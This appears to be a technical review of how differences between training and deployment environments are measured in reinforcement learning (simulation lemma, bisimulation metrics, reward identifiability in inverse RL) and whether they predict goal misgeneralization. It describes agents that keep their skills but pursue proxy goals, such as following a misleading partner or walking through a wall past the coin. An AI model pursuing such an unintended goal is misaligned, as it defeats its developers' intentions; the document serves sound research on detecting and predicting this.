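# Measuring how far a new environment departs from training, and whether that predicts that a learned goal still holds

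## What is measured and what it should predict

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Agents are often trained in one environment and used in another, such as a robot that moves from a simulator to a factory floor or a driving system that moves from one city to the next. Sometimes an agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, one that fit everything in training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists it among the ways AI models come to have goals that conflict with their developers' intentions, and distinguishes it from misspecification, in which the developer or user supplied a flawed goal.

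Researchers in several fields have proposed numerical measures of how much two environments differ. A developer would like to compute such a measure before deployment and use it to predict whether the agent's goal will hold. But people use the words "environment", "goal" and "predict" loosely, and the evidence is hard to interpret without defining them.

### Decision processes, return and regret

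The usual model of an agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition law (the probability of each next state, given the current state and action), a rule for where the agent starts, and a reward function that scores states and actions. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Here "environment" means everything in the MDP except the reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, also treat the reward separately, because this lets them compare two goals in the same environment.

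A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory, a sequence of states and actions. The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. Discounting keeps the sum finite when the trajectory never ends. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return.

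The occupancy measure is a policy's discounted share of time in each state-action pair:

μ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ]

The term in braces is 1 when the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t, and 0 otherwise. For example, an agent that spends its first step in a corridor and every later step in a kitchen has, at γ = 0.9, an occupancy of 0.1 on the corridor and 0.9 on the kitchen. If the reward is 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 in the corridor, multiplying occupancy by reward and dividing by 1 − γ gives the return, 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Much of the mathematics of goal transfer relies on separating the transition law and starting rule, which determine the attainable occupancy measures, from the reward, which determines which of them is best.

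Regret is the return that a policy loses, under the intended goal, compared with the best possible policy in the same environment. Unlike a raw score, it takes into account how hard the environment is. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that the gap between training and test scores can mislead, since the test set may simply be harder or easier, and a model that performs at chance on both has a gap of zero. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that regret does not distinguish a disappointing outcome from a harmful one. A cleaning robot with a regret of 3 may have left half a room dusty or may have broken a vase. The paper proposes also comparing the agent's return with the return that people would get if nobody deployed the agent.

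### Two things that people call a learned goal

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), a program watches an expert and infers a reward under which the expert's behaviour would be optimal. The learned goal is then an explicit function. A developer can carry it to a new environment, throw the old policy away and optimise a fresh one. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a reward inferred from one car in one city and reused to train another car in another city. They call an inferred reward ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if, under every law in the set, the policy that is optimal for the inferred reward has regret of at most ε under the expert's true reward. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement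 Learning*, aim at the same quantity: they try to minimise the worst regret over all the transition laws available. (Both papers add to the return a term that favours some randomness in the policy, which makes the optimal policy unique. Their regret is regret on this adjusted return.)

The other usage concerns a trained policy run unchanged in the new environment. Nobody wrote down its goal, so an observer attributes one to it based on its behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) counts behaviour as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, and does not require the policy to represent the goal internally. Several goals may fit the same behaviour.

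*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) tested whether networks have coherent goals in unfamiliar surroundings. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 276 pairs of objects. For each agent, they fitted one score per object and used the scores to predict pairs they had held back. The scores picked the more frequently chosen object in 89.73% of those pairs, so the agents' preferences were mostly coherent, although nothing in training had required this.

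Evidence about an inferred reward may not apply to a policy's apparent goal, or the reverse. Theorems on reward transfer in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assume that someone plans optimally using the new environment's transition law, so any error must come from the reward. If a policy is instead kept unchanged, its behavior in unfamiliar states depends on how its neural network extrapolates, which these theorems do not model.

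In one case, two parts of the same agent even pointed to different goals. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained in CoinRun, a platform game, with the coin always against the end wall. The agent's actor picks moves, and its critic estimates future reward. When the experimenters made the wall permeable, the critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, but the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. A new policy optimised for the critic's estimates should have stopped at the wall. A critic is not a reward inferred through inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but the case is a reason for caution about inferring one kind of goal from the other.

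The two problems have a common cause. Langosco and colleagues note that in both, several rewards fit the same training behaviour and differ only outside training. Some of this ambiguity is harmless until the environment's transition dynamics change. The standard example is potential shaping, which changes a reward without changing the optimal policy.

### Goal misgeneralization and capability failure

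Shah and colleagues show one agent failing in two ways. In training, it had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it learned to follow an expert partner that knew the order. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around the obstacles and followed it, collecting repeated penalties. This second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it was worse because the agent scored well below zero, while an agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 there.

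A fall in score cannot separate such cases, because the score measures only performance on the intended goal. Suppose a robot learns to carry parcels to a blue door, which in training is always at the north end, and delivers 10 out of 10. In each of three new buildings it delivers 2. The first building has only 2 parcels, so regret is 0. The other two have 10 parcels each, so regret is 8 in both. In the second, the robot keeps jamming against a pillar. In the third, it carries the other 8 parcels without difficulty to the north end, although the blue door is no longer there. To tell the second and third apart, one has to score the robot on "go north" as well, which requires guessing the proxy goal.

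Langosco and colleagues avoid guessing a single proxy by using an approach from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), which distinguishes two ways of describing a system. A device description lists which output follows which input, while an agent description names what the system optimises. The device description works better for a falling stone, since "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain the parabola. The agent description works better for a program that plays Go well, because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights. A thermostat is a borderline case.

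To turn this into a test, one computes two probabilities for an observed trajectory τ:

p(τ | agent) = Σ over rewards R of p(τ | R) · η(R)

p(τ | device) = Σ over policies d of p(τ | d) · η(d)

Here η is the prior weight on each candidate reward or input-output rule. A common choice for p(τ | R) makes a trajectory's probability grow exponentially with its reward under R. By this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if its reward in the new environment is low and the agent probability exceeds the device probability on average over its trajectories there. The same calculation also gives a probability for each candidate goal, by Bayes' rule.

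Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a small grid where the agent should reach a goal square. Lower numbers in the two middle columns mean a better explanation.

| Behaviour | −log p(τ given agent) | −log p(τ given device) | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck from a new start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
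| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The comparison identifies the capability failure, but it does not separate the misgeneralizing policy from the robust one. That requires the other half of the definition, low reward, and Marklund and colleagues observe that the definition never specifies what counts as "low". The grid was also an easy test, because every accessible square was a candidate goal and so the correct goal was among the candidates. The paper concedes that outside such simple environments, a sensible prior over goals is hard to write down and the calculations soon become intractable.

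Later definitions draw the boundary slightly differently. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little tuning would be enough for it to achieve that goal. Otherwise they call the case a capability failure. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, require an agent that is optimal for the training objective in training, but in the new conditions is optimal for some other objective and very suboptimal for the training one, where "very" is again not quantified. They also prove that if two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training and diverge badly elsewhere, then a training method that is indifferent between capable agents may produce one that misgeneralizes. The result does not establish how likely this is, and Shah and colleagues say that their own framework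 does not predict which goal training will produce.

### What can change between training and deployment

The transition law can change. Villin and colleagues mention the mass and friction of objects a robot handles, and road conditions in a driving simulator. If we model other actors as part of the environment, a change in their behavior also changes the transition law, as with the misleading partner among the spheres.

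The mix of situations can change while the physics stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues treat an environment as a collection of levels, each a fully specified layout, and model deployment as a new set of probabilities over the same levels. They focus on the share of distinguishing levels, where pursuing the proxy goal can reduce return under the intended goal. In their example, a mouse learns to find cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. The cheese is elsewhere in a small share α of training levels and a larger share β of deployment levels. They prove that if α is no larger than the shortfall from optimal return allowed in training, some policy that goes to the corner in every level still counts as nearly optimal there. An agent can also shift the mix by its own actions. Shah and colleagues trained one that kept hoarding shields after it had destroyed the monsters.

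The observations can also change while the level and its rules stay the same. In their slides on the coin game, Langosco and colleagues illustrate capability failure by altering the contrast of the picture, which gives the policy new input.

Each measure detects only some of these changes. For example, a distance between transition laws is zero when only the position of the cheese has changed, as long as that position is part of the state.

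Measures also differ in whether they give a yes or no or a matter of degree. In IRL, a rank condition on two transition laws is a yes-or-no algebraic test. If a pair passes, perfect knowledge of the expert's policy in both environments identifies the reward up to a constant. But a pair can pass narrowly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour construct two environments whose transition probabilities are far apart, with one leading to a given state with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25 or slightly more. In both, the agent's actions make little or no difference to what happens next, so the two experts' behaviour is compatible with nearly the same rewards. The pair passes, yet the negative of the true reward is still almost consistent with both experts' behaviour. Passing therefore doesn't protect against inferring the wrong reward from finite data, so they replace the test with principal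 angles, which measure how much two subspaces differ in orientation (here, the subspaces of reward changes that each expert's behaviour cannot reveal). A graded measure like this can show that a pass is narrow, but the user has to decide how large a difference is enough.

### Three standards of prediction

A measure could be good at predicting in three senses, and success in one guarantees little about the others.

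A proved upper bound on regret holds whenever its assumptions are met, but it may be too loose to use. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives the tightest possible limits on what an agent will prefer in a changed environment, given only the agent's past behaviour and its effects. These limits concern the agent's choices rather than its regret, but they can be too loose in the same way. In one example, a medical AI picks between two treatments for new patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. A treatment can be ruled out only if the lower limit on the AI's preference for the other is above zero. The two lower limits are −0.4 and −0.8, which are tighter than the −1 that holds without any data but still too low to rule out either treatment.

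A correct ranking orders environments from those where the goal is most likely to hold to those where it is least likely, without estimating how often it fails in any of them. If an estimate of the failure rate is calibrated, the agent should fail in about 20% of runs among environments with an estimate of 20%. Brown and Young score their predictions of which object an agent will choose in both ways. Directional accuracy measures only whether they correctly predict which object wins more often. The Brier score (the mean squared gap between forecast probability and outcome) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence penalise wrong probabilities. Their forecasts start from an agent's training history, not from a distance between environments, but one could grade a distance in the same way.

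A hypothetical example shows how the standards can differ. Suppose each run either succeeds, with a return of 1, or fails, with a return of 0, and the best policy always succeeds. Expected regret then equals the failure rate.

| New environment | True failure rate | Proved bound | Distance | Flat forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| X | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Y | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
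| Z | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.04 | 0.23 |

The bound holds in every environment, since each entry exceeds the true failure rate. But it is useless for ranking environments, because it orders only three of the six pairs correctly, no better than chance. The distance orders all six correctly, but someone who read it as a bound or a failure rate would expect failures in at most 4% of runs, when half the runs in Z fail. The flat forecast is calibrated because it equals the average failure rate. However, it is the same for every environment, so it can't show which one to avoid, and it isn't a bound, since the failure rates in Y and Z exceed it.

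The flat forecast has a better Brier score than the distance read as a probability (0.177 against 0.215, where lower is better). Someone who knew each true rate would score 0.142. Yet a team with time to inspect only one environment before launch should prefer the distance, because it identifies Z as the one to inspect.

Converting a good ranking into a failure rate requires data on the agent's successes and failures in enough environments, and some reason to think that the next environment resembles them.

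## Proofs from differences in transition probabilities and from bisimulation

When two environments share their states and actions, the plainest way to compare them is to compare their transition laws entry by entry. Total variation distance does this for two probability distributions P and Q:

TV(P, Q) = ½ · Σₓ |P(x) − Q(x)|

This is the share of probability that has to move to turn P into Q. Suppose a robot's "forward" command works with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.8 on a wet one, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. The distance is then 0.1. (Many papers drop the ½ and use the L1 distance, which is 0.2 here.) D is the largest such distance between the two environments over all states and actions.

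### The simulation lemma

If an agent runs the same policy in both environments, D limits how much its return can change. This result is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002 in work on exploration. In the derivation, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are the same in both environments. V(s) is the policy's expected return from state s in the first environment, and V′(s) is its expected return from s in the second. Both lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), the discounted sum of a reward of 1 at every step.

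1. A state's value is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. The rewards cancel, so with P and P′ as the next-state probabilities under the policy, V(s) − V′(s) = γ · [Σ P(x)V(x) − Σ P′(x)V′(x)].
2. Adding and subtracting Σ P(x)V′(x) splits this into γ · Σ P(x)[V(x) − V′(x)] and γ · Σ [P(x) − P′(x)]V′(x).
3. The sum in the first part is an average of value differences, so it is at most the largest one, Δ. The sum in the second part comes only from the probability that moved, which is at most D, and no two values are more than 1/(1−γ) apart. It is therefore at most D/(1−γ).
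4. So Δ ≤ γΔ + γD/(1−γ), which rearranges to Δ ≤ γD/(1−γ)².

The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is roughly how many steps ahead the agent takes into account. It appears squared because a wrong transition can happen at every step, and each one can lose the agent all the later reward.

The bound on regret is twice the bound on the change in a single policy's return. A policy that was optimal in the first environment may have a lower return in the second, and another policy may have a higher return there, so the two changes add up.

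No value can change by more than 1/(1−γ), so the lemma becomes vacuous once D reaches (1−γ)/γ. This threshold is 0.11 at γ = 0.9 and 0.0101 at γ = 0.99, so at the higher γ a shift of about one percentage point in the transition probabilities removes the guarantee.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace part of the trouble to step 4, which lets another D of probability go astray at every step without end. With D = 0.01, this way of counting has written off all the probability after 100 steps. But the two environments keep at least a share 1 − D of their remaining overlap at each step, so after 100 steps at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the probability still agrees. Counting the overlap gives a smaller bound:

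Δ ≤ γD / [(1−γ)(1−γ+γD)]

The table gives both bounds as a percentage of the largest possible value.

| γ | D | Original bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | The same, doubled for regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 9% | 8% | 17% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 90% | 47% | 95% |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 495% | 83% | 166% |

The new bound on value never exceeds 100%, but the bound on regret still does, and it becomes vacuous at the same D as the original bound on value.

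This bound is the best possible using D alone, because some environments attain it. Lobel and Parr construct a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever. In the second environment, the agent has probability D per step of moving from that state to one that gives no reward. At γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, the value falls from 100 to about 50. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that further gains have to come from changing what a simulator is trained to get right, not from sharper analysis of the gap. However, the agent in this example has no choices to make, so every policy is optimal in both environments and regret stays at zero even though about half of the value is lost.

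Using more information than D can give a smaller bound. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) proves a version of the lemma that averages total variation over the state-action pairs the policy visits in one of the environments, and multiplies the average by 2γ/(1−γ)². Suppose the transition probabilities shift by 0.5, but only at pairs that make up 1% of the agent's discounted visits. At γ = 0.9, where values cannot exceed 10, the bound based on the maximum is 45 and the bound based on the average is 0.9. The visits can come from the training environment, so a developer who knows the new transition probabilities at those pairs can compute the average before deployment.

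### Imitating an expert whose environment differs

A similar bound holds in inverse reinforcement learning when the expert and the learner face different transition laws. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that sees how often the expert visits each state. The learner picks the most random policy that would match those frequencies in its own environment, and the calculation also yields a reward. The true reward depends only on states, because the right action for reaching a goal may change with the dynamics and an expert's preference for a particular action should not carry over.

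They compare this learner with a luckier one, whose expert demonstrated in the learner's own environment. Under the true reward, the gap between the two learners' returns is at most

γ · R_max · d / (1−γ)²

where R_max is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest L1 distance between the transition laws, or 2D. Viano and colleagues show that this bound is tight too. It is no more generous than the simulation lemma: with rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, it is vacuous from d = 0.11. Its most practical use may be for a learner that first builds a simulator of the expert's environment, since the formula gives an accuracy that would be good enough.

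The guarantee covers the learner's return in its own environment and doesn't establish that the inferred reward is right. Viano and colleagues discuss fitting a reward in some third environment and then optimising it in the learner's. But the fitted reward depends on the assumed environment, and without knowing the expert's transition law, we can't tell which candidate reward captures what the expert wanted. So they don't try to choose among the rewards, and instead look for a policy that does reasonably well under the worst transition law within some distance of the learner's own.

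A lemma in the same paper holds the reward fixed and bounds how far the best policy (again defined with a term that favours randomness) moves when the transition law changes. The bound grows with d and is zero only when d is zero. So an agent with an unchanged goal may have to act differently in a new environment, and different behaviour alone is poor evidence that the goal has changed.

### Building the bisimulation metric

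Total variation weights all displaced probability equally. Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describes a grid with an exact copy of itself stacked on top, where the agent has a 50% chance of jumping to the other layer at each move. The two layers are interchangeable for planning, yet the total variation between a version where the agent always jumps and one where it never does is 1, the maximum.

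Bisimulation, an idea from concurrency theory, handles this by grouping states that behave alike. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. In the stacked grid, each square is bisimilar to its copy. Transition probabilities estimated from data almost never match exactly, so even bisimilar states will usually fail this test. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012; first presented in 2004) replaces the test with a distance that is zero for bisimilar states and grows as two states' behavior differs more.

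The distance has two ingredients. One is the difference in immediate reward. The other is the Kantorovich distance between the successors, also known as the Wasserstein or optimal transport distance. Picture P as heaps of earth and Q as holes with the same total volume, and let d(i, j) be the cost of carrying one unit of earth from i to j. The Kantorovich distance W is the cost of the cheapest way to fill the holes:

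W(P, Q; d) = min over plans λ of Σᵢⱼ λᵢⱼ · d(i, j)

Here λᵢⱼ is the amount of probability carried from i to j. The amounts leaving i must add up to P(i), and those arriving at j must add up to Q(j). If a robot always ends up in the kitchen in one environment, but half the time in the kitchen and half the time in the pantry in another, and the two rooms are at distance 1, W is 0.5. If the second room is instead a cellar at distance 8 from the kitchen, W is 4. Total variation is 0.5 in both cases.

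For two states s and t, the bisimulation metric is

d(s, t) = max over actions a of { |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a); d) }

The definition is recursive because the distance d between two states depends on the distances between their successors. We can compute d by starting with all distances at zero and applying the formula repeatedly. The first pass gives the largest reward differences, the second adds differences one step ahead, and so on. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the distances converge to a single solution, called a fixed point. With γ = 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, 44 passes bring every distance to within 0.1 of its final value.

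Ferns and colleagues proved that this metric limits differences in optimal value:

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t)

The proof is by induction on the same passes. Suppose that after some pass, the values of any two states differ by no more than d, the distance computed so far between them. By a standard result about optimal transport, W is also the largest gap between a function's average under P and its average under Q, among functions whose values at any two states differ by no more than d. The value function is one such function, so the gap in expected future value is at most W. Adding the reward difference and taking the worst action keeps the inequality true on the next pass.

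### Extending it to pairs of environments

The metric described so far compares states within one environment. To compare states from two environments, some early work combined the environments into one large one and computed the ordinary metric there. The two sets of states never overlap, so the total variation between the next-state distributions of a state in one and a state in the other is always 1 and can't be used to simplify the calculation. Later work defines the distance between states in different environments directly.

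A second difficulty is that the formula above compares "left" with "left", even if the new building is a mirror image of the old one and "left" should be compared with "right". Taylor, Precup and Panangaden introduced lax bisimulation in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms*. It matches each action with the most similar action in the other state. They prove that the resulting bound on optimal values is tighter than the one from ordinary bisimulation.

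Castro and Precup (2010), in *Using Bisimulation for Policy Transfer in MDPs*, used such distances to carry a policy from a small task to a large one. Santara, Madan and colleagues (2019) describe the procedure in *ExTra*. For each state in the new environment, the program takes the optimal value of every old state and subtracts the distance between the two states. It picks the old state with the highest result, then takes the new action most similar to the best action in that old state. An old state with value 10 at distance 3 guarantees a return of 7, while one with value 5 at distance 1 guarantees only 4, so the program prefers the more distant match.

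In *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, Tao, Xu and You (2025) point out that earlier extensions had been used without proof that they behave like distances. They define the metric between a state s in environment 1 and a state s′ in environment 2 by the same formula as before, with each environment's own rewards and transition law, and prove three properties of it.

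- Symmetry: the distance is the same in whichever order one takes the environments.
- A triangle inequality across three environments: the distance from a simulator to a factory is at most the distance from the simulator to a test hall plus the distance from the test hall to the factory.
- A bound when the state spaces are identical: the distance between a state and its counterpart is at most the largest value of |R₁ − R₂| + γR̄ · TV/(1−γ), divided by 1−γ. Here R̄ is the largest reward difference between any state in one environment and any state in the other, for the same action.

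The distance is therefore zero when nothing has changed. If the rewards are the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1, the last bound is at most γD/(1−γ)², the expression in the original simulation lemma. The bisimulation distance can be much smaller than that, as in the stacked grid.

Their theorem on policy transfer supposes that someone maps each new state to an old one and lets the agent do there what it did in the old state. Then

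worst regret in environment 2 ≤ [2/(1−γ)] · (largest distance between matched states) + [(1+γ)/(1−γ)] · (worst regret in environment 1)

"Worst" means the worst over all possible states. At γ = 0.9 the multipliers are 20 and 19. With rewards between 0 and 1, the guarantee is vacuous at any γ once the largest distance reaches 0.5, and distances can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The guarantee is loose even when the environments are identical. If a policy's worst regret is 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that it is at most 1.9. If a developer knows only D and substitutes it into the theorem, the bound grows with the cube of the horizon. For an optimal policy and unchanged rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is 1,800 · D at γ = 0.9, compared with 180 · D from the doubled simulation lemma. But the theorem also covers environments with different states, and policies that were not optimal to begin with.

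Tao and colleagues tested the bound on randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions, in 100 trials at each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. It exceeded the true regret consistently, as a proved bound must, while an earlier measure without a proof sometimes fell below it. The more interesting question is how loose it was. In a longer paper, Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes*, ran 100 trials at each of three discount factors, always moving an optimal policy, and also plotted the bound multiplied by 1−γ. Even this reduced figure was above the true regret in every trial. So at γ = 0.9, the proved bound was at least ten times too large every time. The authors suggest using the reduced figure as a practical guide but have no proof for it. (They also report that the metric tracked losses better than total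 variation did when they moved policies from simulators to a real wireless network.)

### Objections and replies

Castro's main complaint is that bisimulation is pessimistic, because the formula takes the maximum over all actions, including ones that no sensible agent would choose. If a ledge has a net under it in one building and none in the other, the bisimulation distance between the two ledges is large, even for a robot that never steps off. In Castro's own example, an agent can collect K at every step from either of two states, but only by choosing action a in one and action b in the other. At γ = 0.9, both states have an optimal value of 10K. The distance between them is also 10K, so the bound allows their optimal values to differ by 10K even though they are equal. Castro and Precup had already found that this pessimism hurts policy transfer.

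Lax bisimulation repairs that example, because it matches a with b and gives a distance of zero. It doesn't help with the ledge, where stepping off has no good match in the other building. Castro's answer is on-policy bisimulation, which drops the maximum and compares the average reward and average transitions under a chosen policy π:

d_π(s, t) = |R_π(s) − R_π(t)| + γ · W(P_π(·|s), P_π(·|t); d_π)

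The on-policy distance bounds the difference in π's own value, and Tao and colleagues prove the same for states in two different environments. But regret depends on the return that the best alternative policy could achieve, and this distance is computed only for π. Castro also acknowledges that one sometimes wants the worst case, for example when guaranteeing safe behaviour. An estimate of the on-policy distance from training runs covers only the states that those runs reached.

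*MICo* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2021) raises two further problems. Computing the distance takes a lot of computation, because each pass has to solve a transport problem for every pair of states and every action. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, that is 5 million problems, each taking on the order of a billion operations. It also takes a lot of data, because estimates of W from sampled transitions are generally biased. Tao and colleagues give a formula for how many samples suffice. For 20 states, γ = 0.9 and rewards that differ by at most 1, the formula gives about 6 million samples of every state-action pair to estimate the distance to within 1 with 95% confidence, when the largest possible distance is 10.

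The other problem is that the original metric bounds only differences in optimal values. Castro, Kastner and colleagues construct two states at distance 1/(1−γ) whose values under a particular bad policy differ by k times that distance, with k above 1. An agent that has learned the wrong goal follows a policy that is bad by the intended standard, so this limitation matters more here than in comparisons of well-trained agents.

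The MICo paper defines its own distance, also called MICo, which is on-policy and avoids optimal transport. It draws a successor for each of the two states independently and averages the distance between them. With 1,000 states and 5 actions, each pass takes about 5,000 times less computation. The calculation also works from samples without bias, and the result still bounds differences in the policy's value. But a state with random successors has a positive distance from itself, because two independent draws can land in different places. In one of the paper's examples, a state is 1.06 away from itself. This is awkward for comparing environments, since a positive distance would no longer show that anything had changed. Subtracting the self-distances solves this, but the result no longer bounds differences in value. In the same example, the corrected distance is 1.29 and the true difference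 in value is 1.8. Adding MICo to the training of game-playing agents improved scores across 60 Atari games. This is evidence that it helps agents learn useful features, not that it forecasts what happens to them in other environments.

### A change in value is not a change in goal

These proofs all concern value under a single specified reward, whereas goal misgeneralization involves two, the intended reward and a proxy. Total variation does not depend on reward, so the simulation lemma gives the same bound for the intended goal and for every proxy scaled to lie between 0 and 1. One therefore cannot tell from D which of them the agent will keep pursuing.

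The bounds are still relevant. If a policy is close to optimal from every state in the training environment, and D is tiny, then its regret in the new environment is small too, whatever goal one attributes to it. The mouse does not meet the first condition. When only its cheese has moved, D is zero, and so is the bisimulation distance between each state and itself. In the theorem of Tao and colleagues, the failure is therefore counted entirely in the other term, the worst regret in the training environment, which includes states with the cheese somewhere else. The mouse was already going to the wrong place in those states. The theorem is correct, but the training score barely reflects this regret because it averages over the states the mouse actually started from, almost all of which had cheese in the corner.

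The distance can also be large when the optimal policies stay the same. Adding 0.5 to every reward in an environment with rewards between 0 and 0.5 changes no optimal policy. At γ = 0.9, however, it puts every state at distance 5 from its counterpart, and with each state matched to itself, the transfer theorem allows a regret of 100. A policy that was optimal before the change still has zero regret, and no policy could have a regret above 5.

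Computing a bisimulation distance requires a reward, and in inverse reinforcement learning the developer has only the inferred one. A small distance then limits the loss under the inferred reward, but the loss under the expert's true reward can still be large if the inferred reward is wrong in states the expert never visited.

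## Proofs from the angle between environments: when an inferred reward transfers

An inferred reward can also contain errors that make no difference until the transition law changes. A series of papers since 2021 works out which errors these are and how different two environments must be before the errors matter. This difference is measured as an angle. A large angle can be good or bad for transfer, depending on which two environments are compared.

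### What one expert's behaviour leaves open

Potential shaping starts from an arbitrary number v(s) for each state, the potential. To the reward for taking action a in state s, it adds

v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Each step adds the potential of the agent's current state to its reward and subtracts the discounted average potential of the next state. The following step adds the subtracted amount back on average, so over a trajectory only the potential of the starting state remains. Since no policy can change where the agent starts, every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, and the best policy remains the same.

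The shaping terms cancel only under the transition law P in the formula. For example, a robot in a corridor can wait or go forward into a kitchen, where it then stays. On a dry floor, "forward" works with probability 0.9. The true reward is 0.1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 in the corridor, and γ is 0.9. With a potential of 10 for the kitchen and 0 for the corridor, shaping adds 1 to the reward for each step in the kitchen (10 − 0.9 · 10) and subtracts 8.1 from the reward for each attempt to go forward (0.9 · 0.9 · 10). The table gives the return of a robot that starts in the corridor and keeps going forward. A robot that waits gets 0 in every case.

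| Floor | Chance that "forward" works | Return under the true reward | Return under the shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.9 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Wet | 0.8 | 0.88 | −0.22 |

Nobody could tell the two rewards apart by watching an expert on the dry floor, but on the wet floor a robot that optimises the shaped reward waits in the corridor forever, with a regret of 0.88.

The matrix E copies the potential v(s) to every action in state s, and the matrix P gives the average potential of the next state for each state and action. The possible shaping terms are the vectors (E − γP)v. They form a subspace of the space of rewards, the image of E − γP, which I will call the shaping subspace. This subspace depends on P, so it generally changes when the transition law does.

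Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved that shaping is the only ambiguity if the expert behaves in a particular way. Their expert maximises the return plus λ times a measure of the policy's randomness (its entropy), and so picks each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's long-run value. This makes the expert's choices informative about amounts. At λ = 1, an expert who goes left 73% of the time and right 27% values left about 1 more than right. A strictly optimal expert would go left every time, whether the gap was 1 or 0.001, and even a reward of zero everywhere would fit, since it makes every policy optimal. For the partly random expert π, the rewards that fit are exactly

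r(s, a) = λ · log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

with one reward for each choice of v. A count of the unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward has 100 entries. The expert's policy supplies 80 independent numbers, because the five probabilities in each state must add up to 1. The missing 20 are the potentials.

### A second expert and a yes-or-no test

Observing a second expert with the same reward but a different transition law can rule out some of the rewards that fit the first expert's behavior. On the wet floor, for example, an expert with the true reward mostly goes forward, while an expert with the shaped reward mostly waits. With both experts, the only reward changes that remain undetermined are those that count as shaping under both transition laws, which form the intersection of the two shaping subspaces. This intersection always includes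 adding a constant to every reward, which is harmless, so the best possible result is an intersection that contains only the constants.

Cao and colleagues stated this condition in a form that is hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a calculation. Put the two matrices side by side and count the independent columns:

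rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states. Each matrix contributes |S| independent columns, and the shared constant reduces the total by one, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank is lower, the two experts' behavior doesn't rule out some change to the reward that could matter in another environment. In 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, the maximum.

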